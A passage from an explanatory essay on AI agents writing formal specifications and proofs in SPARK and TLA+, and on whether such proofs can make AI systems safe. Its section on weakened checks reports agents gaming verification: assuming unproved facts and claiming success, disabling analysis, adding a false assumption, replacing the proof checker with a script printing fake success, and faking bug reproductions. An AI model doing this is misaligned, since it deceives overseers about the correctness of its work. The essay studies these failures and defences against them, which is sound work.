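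The other defect was in SSH, the protocol for logging in to a remote computer. Each encryption key is a hash of four items in a fixed order:

> K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID

K is the secret that the two sides share, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that identifies which key is being derived. The agent's code swapped H and X. The opening exchange still worked, because it depends only on H. The fault appeared when the program tried to decrypt its first encrypted packet from OpenSSH, the standard implementation. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would not have revealed the fault, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

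A full functional contract might not have caught the swap, because the agent writes the contract from its own reading of the standard. If it misreads the order of the fields, GNATprove will prove that the code uses the wrong order. The agent also wrote many of the tests, which Philipp did not audit separately. Philipp therefore suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that a prover can use, so that the agent no longer writes both the contract and the code.

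Developers of gates can't count on such outside help, because nobody publishes test vectors for a company's refund rules and there is no independent implementation to connect to. Somebody at the company has to work out some of the right answers without looking at what the agent wrote. That means going through at most 128 combinations for the payment gate's decision step, but it could take much longer for a rule about who is entitled to request a payment.

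### Models that recite a textbook

With TLA+, an AI may also go wrong by writing a model that is good in itself but describes a different system. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures this. The AI receives the source code of one of eleven real systems and must write a TLA+ model of it. The systems range from a 213-line lock in an operating system to the 5,360-line leader election in ZooKeeper. Each task lists the actions that the model must contain and the details it should leave out.

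The benchmark scores each model in four stages:

1. Syntax: does the TLA+ parser accept the model?
2. Execution: what share of the model's actions can TLC run without an error?
3. Conformance: what share of the program's logged actions can the model reproduce in trace validation?
4. Invariants: what share of a list of properties, written by people who know the system, does the model satisfy?

Only a model that compiles and runs reaches the last two stages. An AI may name variables differently than the programmers did, so another language model matches up the names.

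In the original tests, four language models received the source code of etcd's Raft library, a long prompt and a few chances to correct errors. Only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model that reached the third stage, and that model matched 8% of the code's actions. Across all the systems, the AI-written models violated 8% of the safety properties and 42% of the liveness properties, often because a fairness assumption was missing or wrong.

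Newer language models do better but still often fail the later stages. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, a May 2026 article by the benchmark's developers, reports on 11 models from families such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The leading models score close to 100% on syntax but average about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Invariant scores range from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

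In one of the article's examples, Claude produced a polished model of etcd's Raft library that passed the syntax check and ran in TLC. But it was the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little about etcd.

Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper also contained two specific errors. A ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each of the other servers, but the model kept the old votes too. It could therefore reach states that the real system never enters, which leads to false alarms. The model also ignored messages from a later election round than the server's own, whereas a real server moves to the later round and then handles the message. The model therefore lacked states that the real system enters in every election, so TLC couldn't find bugs in them.

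An AI modeling a payment gate could easily make the second kind of error by treating the freeze check and the payment as one step when the code does them in two.

The blog post *SysMoBench* (2026), which shares its title with the benchmark, points out that five of the seven distributed systems solve variants of one problem, getting servers to agree or to elect a leader. The scores may therefore poorly predict how well AI would model other software, including gates.

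### Letting the code correct the model

The figures above come from language models that mostly work from a prompt, whereas a coding agent can also run the program, look at the result and try again. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the same research group that uses this ability to find bugs. Its agents, usually running on Claude Opus 4.8, first infer what the program is supposed to guarantee, and must cite evidence such as a comment, a test or an old bug report. They then write a TLA+ model, add log statements to the program and correct the model until it matches the recorded runs. TLC searches the model for violations of these guarantees. For each violation, the agents write a test that tries to force the same sequence of events on the real program.

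Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and several Raft libraries. Of these bugs, 207 were new and 42 were known but not yet fixed. The team has reported 89 bugs to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking found 200 of the 249, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code.

One of the bugs was a deadlock in libgomp, a library that comes with the GCC compiler and lets a program use several processor cores. It had been there since 2021. A thread could be woken to do some work and go back to sleep without doing it, after which no thread could continue. The run that found this bug and one other took about six hours of computing, and people then spent 1.5 hours confirming them.

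Checking one system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57 in fees. The same researchers had spent months writing models of ZooKeeper and an operating system by hand.

On five systems, the team compared Specula with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, running on the same language model:

| System | SysMoBench score | Bugs found | False bug reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specula | 100% | 62 | 0 |
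| Claude Code with standard TLA+ tools | 82% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Code alone | 81% | 2 | 5 |

The perfect score deserves some caution because the same group designed the benchmark and the tool, and wrote the list of properties for these five systems. The difference in bugs is more convincing. It also suggests that the ordinary agent already knew enough TLA+, since the standard tools hardly helped. Specula's agents had a procedure that kept comparing the model with the code.

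Of the violations that Specula tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs, and in 48.8% the model or the invariant was wrong. A counterexample from an AI-written model is therefore about as likely to be a false alarm as a bug until someone reproduces it on the real program.

Specula is much less informative when it finds nothing. Cheng and colleagues do not guarantee that the agents model everything that matters. Only 0.9% of the invariants are liveness properties. For 87% of the invariants, the evidence includes the program's own code or comments, so a mistake the programmers made consistently could become a requirement.

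MongoDB can be set to report data as safely stored when most servers hold it only in memory, a weaker guarantee than Raft's. Specula found this change in the project's history and wrote a weaker invariant to match. That was right because the developers had made the change deliberately to gain speed. If they had made it by mistake, the same reasoning could have hidden the bug.

### Invariants that cannot fail

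An AI that is rewarded whenever TLC finds no violation can always succeed by writing an invariant that is true of everything. Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Prover*, had to deal with this when they trained a small open-weight language model to write TLA+ from descriptions, with TLC's verdict as the reward. The simplest such invariant is:

```tla
TypeOK == TRUE
```

Their remedy is mutation testing. Once a specification has passed TLC, a program changes its invariant slightly and runs TLC again. If TLC still finds no violation, the original invariant probably ruled nothing out, and the specification doesn't count as a success. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and the invariant requires it to stay between 0 and N, changing the range to 1 to N should make TLC report a violation in the first state.

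The trained model solved 9 of 30 test problems, and all nine specifications also passed the mutation test. Under a different training method, seven specifications passed TLC but only six passed the mutation test, because one had an empty invariant. Open-weight models without this training averaged 8.6% on a similar set of problems, with no mutation test. With only 30 problems, each one changes the result by 3.3 percentage points. The trained model solved none of the problems on concurrency, communication or transactions, which are what engineers mostly use TLA+ for. It is far smaller than the leading models, so these results don't show what those models can do, but the mutation test is useful whichever model writes the specification.

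It is a minimum requirement, however. Here is an invariant for the freeze model:

```tla
phase \in {"idle", "checked", "done"}
```

If "done" is removed from the list, TLC reports a violation as soon as a payment goes out, so the invariant counts as meaningful. But both the faulty gate and the repaired one satisfy the invariant. Only a deliberate mistake in the model itself, as suggested for HELM, would show that it does not protect against late payments. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant can pass their test and still miss the interesting behaviour, and they advise treating the output as a first draft for people to review.

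### Proofs in place of bounded checks

So far the agents have used TLC, whose results hold only for small instances. TLAPS-Bench, a collection of proof tasks that includes the example of Raft's stronger invariant, tests whether agents can write proofs that hold for any number of servers. It contains 265 properties to prove, drawn from 95 specifications. In November 2026 Cheng and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on a harder subset of 70 properties. A property counted as proved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

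| Model, at its highest effort setting | Properties proved | Total cost | Cost per proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 of 70 | $329 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 70 | $1,086 | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 of 70 | $5,602 | $373 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 of 70 | $31 | $4 |

The costs include failed attempts. Sol's 31 proofs averaged about 500 lines each. At its lowest effort setting, Sol still proved 25 properties for 98 dollars in total. Money is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to machine-checked proof of the properties an agent can prove.

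Sol and Astra both proved all 15 properties, including liveness, of FLASH, a protocol that keeps a computer's processors from working with outdated copies of shared data. For a model of etcd's Raft library, Sol proved that each term has at most one leader but could not prove that committed logs agree. AI may still be able to prove that logs agree, since Antithesis' team obtained a proof of a similar property for its own model of the library.

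Most failures came from the difficulty described earlier, finding a strong enough inductive invariant. In more than 500 attempts, the agents handed the solvers an entire property without breaking it into steps. Terra tried to prove two leadership properties of ZooKeeper by writing about 13,000 lines on messages, transactions and synchronisation, but ran out of budget and proved nothing. Astra proved both properties by treating recorded votes and votes still in transit alike, as claims of support for a leader, and showing that every action preserves these claims.

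The work also exposed 46 problems in the specifications, 35 of which people have since fixed. For example, an agent preparing the proof tasks found that a model of MongoDB wrongly allowed one transaction to go through two routers that read the data as of different times. The earlier model checks had missed this because they used only one router.

### How agents weakened the checks

In several of these experiments, agents made a check easier to pass instead of making the code or the proof correct. When Philipp's agent could not prove its first version of ML-KEM, it assumed the missing facts with `pragma Assume` and reported success. A person noticed this during review, and the instruction file now forbids it. The agent then began marking parts of the code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from the analysis. Philipp could not ban that setting because code that deals with the network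 or the operating system needs it, so a person still has to judge each use.

Cheng and colleagues observed three tricks in their TLA+ proof runs. One agent added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which any theorem follows. Another relied on a lemma without proving it. A third replaced the proof checker with a short script that printed "All 214 obligations proved".

Specula's agents sometimes loosened a model until it matched the recorded runs. In one model of a Raft library, a late message could erase entries that were already committed. Trace validation accepted the model, but TLC found that this behavior broke a basic rule of Raft. Antithesis also relied on both kinds of check.

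The strength of the language model also mattered. When Specula ran on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent faked the reproduction of six bugs by putting the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions explicitly forbade. This did not happen with Claude Opus 4.8. Stronger models may still cheat, however, since the tricks in TLAPS-Bench came from more recent runs.

Computer Things describes a milder version from everyday use. When TLC found a race condition, the agent often proposed resolving the violation by declaring race conditions acceptable.

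TLAPS-Bench now blocks the three tricks automatically. The model and the theorem are in files that the agent cannot change. A program rejects new assumptions and traces every lemma that a proof depends on, and the final check runs on a fresh copy of the tools. This works because people settle the theorem before the agent starts. By contrast, Philipp's agent wrote its own contracts, and a contract that is too weak is hard to spot because it looks like ordinary code.

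SPARK suits the same arrangement because Ada keeps the specification and the body of a package in separate files. A person could write the specification of `Gate`, including the contract of `Decide`, and lock that file while the agent works on the body. A script could reject any `pragma Assume` or `SPARK_Mode => Off` in the body, since a function that only combines three results and a switch needs neither.

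### What people still have to review

An experiment at Anthropic prompted Wayne's article on the limits of TLA+. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software libraries in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections for bugs and race conditions.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss what such a run establishes. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification and so has an interest in the answer. They accept that the bugs are real and call the method excellent for finding more, but they think it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. If an AI writes the model, the theorem and the proof, and nobody reads the model and theorem, either can be wrong without any warning.

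In one example, the researchers gave an AI the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45), and asked for a formal version. The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and the false claim can be proved. `NoLateRun` held vacuously in much the same way for the payment gate with two operations.

A second AI is not a dependable reviewer either. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for a Rust verifier, in which language models judging the specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

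Their argument fits the evidence from Specula. Once someone has reproduced a bug on the real program, the finding no longer depends on the model. A developer can run the test and watch the program hang, even if the model is wrong in many other places. A run that reports no violation lacks such support, because its value depends on every part of the model and on which properties someone thought to include. The 16 corrections and Specula's 68 confirmed bugs are therefore strong evidence that AI-written models find faults, but they do not show that the remaining code is correct.

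Reviewers have to read different things in the two languages. GNATprove translates the program itself, so a reviewer of AI-written SPARK can skip the loop invariants and ghost code, however long they are, but has to read the contracts, any assumptions and any code left out of the analysis. For the payment gate's decision step, this is only a two-line contract. A reviewer of AI-written TLA+ has to read both the properties and the model, and check which operations the model treats as a single step, which actions it assumes to be fair and how many payments it allows. Trace validation and reproduced bugs replace part of this review, but only for behaviour that occurs in the recorded runs.

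In the SPARK experiments, people and tests do almost all the checking of the order of events. GNATprove did not check whether messages in any of the secunet protocols arrive and take effect in a safe order, and Philipp names a protocol verifier as the next tool to add. For a gate, TLC could check this order. A person would then have to read the contract of `Decide` and the property `NoLateRun`, both short, before the agent starts work, and afterwards compare the steps of the agent's model with the operations in its code.

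## How far such proofs can make an AI system safe

The proofs described so far cover only the software itself. A payment gate with a complete proof may still pay a swindler, because its contract does not cover what happens to the money afterwards. Some researchers want to extend proofs to such consequences, and others doubt that this can work. A more modest position is that proofs should cover the ordinary software around a learned model, but not the model's reasoning.

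### Guaranteed safe AI

The ambitious version comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose 17 authors include Seshia. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
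- A verifier establishes that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model.

The verifier acts as a gate that must approve every output before it reaches the world. The payment gate's contract relates inputs to a verdict, but a guaranteed safe payment agent would also need a model that relates each payment to its results, such as whether the company can still pay wages at the end of the month.

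The guarantee need not be a proof that harm is impossible. It can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and it is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps, the policy is then safe in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. One remedy in the paper is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or switch to a safe mode.

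Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by rigour, from black-box simulators, through expert-audited causal models, to models verified against the laws of physics. The speed limit in the Mars rover's proof is a hand-written, one-line world model, and even that line was false when the sonar turned.

Advocates of proofs argue that testing is too weak. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also behave well only when it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. They say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory and explicit safety margins more than it supports proofs, since engineers do not prove that a bridge will stand.

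### Can a world model be good enough?

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on random inputs. Seshia and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with modeling human drivers, because drivers vary and a model of them depends on its data and on the features its designers chose.

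Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the best reply, which is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a safety proof may need a model to predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and perhaps more. It also doesn't require measuring the starting state completely, which would be hopeless for a human body or a city.

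A model can be sound but too loose to be useful, as Seshia and colleagues warn about assumptions in traffic. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. That is too sweeping for a slow rover, where a limit on speed provides most of what such a model needs. But advocates have not yet demonstrated a useful sound overapproximation for traffic or human psychology.

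Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions that are sufficient for the required property and that the system can check with little overhead as it runs. If an assumption fails, a backup can take over. The guarantee is conditional on these assumptions, and the monitor checks whether they hold. Hatfield-Dodds replies that a real guarantee would make such monitoring unnecessary. That is not true of a conditional guarantee, but the reply does count against the word "guaranteed", since safety also depends on the monitor detecting a failed assumption in time for the backup to help.

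A dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows how much a safety proof depends on the choice of specification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the position paper, had proposed that such machines should run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is harmless to humans, which would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answers that they meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and a gatekeeper refuses all others. A programmer could verify that check in SPARK, but the proof would not show that the permitted sequences are harmless, which the board would have to judge.

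Ammann proposes testing whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This is far easier than simulating a whole body. The test errs on the side of caution, so it would also block some useful gene therapies. It covers only human infection, so a wheat disease would pass.

### Can anyone specify harm, or verify the model itself?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute may fail once a capable AI optimises against it. To address this, Ammann proposes specifying only which situations the system must avoid, rather than everything people want. With a backup controller, the verifier can require even less, namely that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over within the next few steps.

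This approach suits power grids and supply chains. Ammann concedes that it does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. This limit matters because Ammann intends the approach for AI so capable that talking to it directly may be unsafe, as it might manipulate people. One commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

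Ammann's partial answer is to give such an AI only problems whose solution is provably unique. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, so its answer carries at most one bit of information, too little for a hidden message. If a problem has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits. This limit holds only for problems with a single right answer, and few tasks that people want done are like that.

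The learned model is a further obstacle because, as Hatfield-Dodds points out, even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro accepts that direct proofs about today's large models are impractical. He proposes that the AI deliver each solution with a proof, which the gatekeeper can check with little computation, however the AI found the solution. This approach works well wherever a specification exists. The experiments in which agents wrote proofs for GNATprove and TLAPS support it, though people still had to check what the agents had proved.

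Hatfield-Dodds's strongest objection is that advocates of guaranteed safety use closed, well-understood domains to show that it is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is necessary. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together achieve a lot, especially by securing critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable case for doing the work, but general AI systems outside those applications would still have no guarantee.

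### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which began as an attempt to achieve the ambitious version. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable gatekeepers.

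Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis, explains two changes to the programme. AI advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own models to building tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers also began to look unlikely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

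Neither change shows that gatekeepers cannot work. The programme still aims to reach energy, transport and medical devices, using a main controller, a monitor and a backup. But its immediate goal is now verified software, for which the evidence is strongest. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but does not see this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

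Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, which matches what happened in the experiments with AI-written code. The thesis leaves open how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in use. For example, a customer who receives a correct proof of a payment gate cannot tell from it whether the company's server runs that gate.

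### The modest position as an argument

The modest position avoids world models and treats the AI as a component that may propose anything. Written out, the argument that a gate makes an agent safe has four premises:

1. Every harmful effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate sees enough to recognise harm.
3. The rule is right, so it refuses whatever the gate can recognise as harmful.
4. The code follows the rule.

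If all four are true, the agent causes no harm. SPARK and TLA+ support them very unevenly:

| Premise | SPARK | TLA+ | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harmful effect passes through the gate | Preconditions can rule out calls that skip a check, but only in SPARK code | Covers only the routes in the model | An operating system and network that block all other routes |
| The gate sees enough | No support | Can expose a gap if the model includes the fact that the gate cannot see | Better information |
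| The rule is right | Can show that code meeting one contract also meets another | Can produce runs that people recognise as unwanted | People who know what the rule is for |
| The code follows the rule | Strong support for each call | Strong support for the order of events in the design | A correct compiler, and code that matches the model |

The second premise is easy to overlook because it concerns the gate's information rather than its logic. If a harmful request and a harmless one look identical to the gate, it must treat them alike under any rule, so it either allows the harm or blocks legitimate work.

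A proof of the fourth premise helps most when a company is unsure of its code. For a rough estimate, suppose the company is 90% sure of each of the other three premises, and that all four are independent. If it is only 70% sure of its code, a proof that removes this doubt raises its confidence in the whole argument from 51% to 73%. If testing has already made it 99% sure, the proof adds less than one percentage point, and the effort would do more good elsewhere.

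### McCann's theory of governed effects

McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, turns much of the modest position into theorems, most checked by machine in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The theory describes Mashin, a system for AI workflows that McCann's company develops. In the model, a workflow can only issue directives, such as a web request, a memory operation or a call to a language model. A governance operator puts each directive through four checks, including trust and permission. If all four pass, the operator carries out the directive and records it. If any check fails, it loops forever and does nothing.

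The main theorem in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) states that no effect occurs in any workflow, even one that never ends, without a governance check before it. The paper adds that when all checks pass, a workflow produces the same result as it would without governance. A refused workflow never finishes, so the model trades liveness for safety. The specification of the actual interpreter is more practical because it requires a refusal to return a reason.

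McCann's main theorem is weaker than it sounds. It defines safety with a flag that must be true whenever an effect occurs. Any governance check turns the flag on, even if the check fails, and nothing turns it off. An operator that made one check, ignored its failure and then carried out every directive would therefore count as safe. McCann's operator does refuse denied directives, but the definition of safety doesn't require it to. A separate theorem about the interpreter's specification fills part of this gap by showing that a denied directive has no effect.

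McCann translated the specification into a small test program and compared it with the running system on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th input exposed a bug. The specification allowed a command that the real system rejected, because a permission was missing from the system's list. After the repair, the two matched on every input.

McCann proves the first of the four premises within the model and assumes that the real system has no hidden effects. The tests support the fourth premise. The model handles directives one at a time, so it does not cover a freeze that arrives between a check and its effect. A TLA+ model can cover that case.

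McCann also argues, in a proof on paper, that a black-box component such as a language model is mathematically necessary. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, but that theorem, like the earlier result on sorting arbitrary programs, does not rule out proofs about one particular program. The better reason to leave a language model's reasoning unverified is that nobody has a specification of good reasoning to check it against.

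The theory is designed to exclude the content of what passes through the gate. McCann states that it does not cover whether a model's output is harmful or factually wrong.

### An approved write with false content

Suppose an agent maintains the supplier database from which the payment gate takes its list of approved recipients. A second gate allows a write to this database only if a clerk has approved exactly that write:

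```ada
procedure Write (Item, Approved : Change) with
  Pre => Item = Approved;
```

A `Change` consists of a supplier, a field and a new value, and `Approved` is the change the clerk signed. GNATprove has proved that every call meets the precondition. TLC has found no order of events in which the agent can alter a change after the clerk approves it.

The agent receives a forged e-mail giving a new bank account for a supplier. The agent proposes the change, the clerk checks the number against the e-mail and approves it, and the gate writes it to the database. The next day the agent proposes to pay that supplier's invoice. The requester is entitled to ask, the amount is within the limit and the account is on the list, so the payment gate sends the money to the forger, even though both gates worked exactly as proved.

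The second premise has failed because the gate cannot distinguish a forged change from a genuine one. An engineer can show this in TLA+ by adding a variable for the supplier's real account and requiring every write to match it. TLC will report a violation as soon as the clerk approves a false number and the gate writes it. A rule that checks only the write and its approval cannot prevent this without also blocking genuine changes.

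The company can add more checks to the gate. For example, it could require an employee to confirm each new account by calling the supplier on a number already on file. SPARK can then prove that no write happens without a recorded confirmation, but not that the employee made the call. This is still an improvement, because phone calls are easier to audit than a clerk's ability to spot forgeries.

Verified software can also limit the harm from a false write. Suppose a payment gate refuses to pay any account that has changed within the last three days, and the company notifies the supplier through the old contact details. The supplier then has time to object, and engineers can verify the three-day rule without knowing which account numbers are correct. A delay does not help when a write must take effect at once and its result cannot be undone, such as when a medical pump reads a new dose from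 a patient's record.
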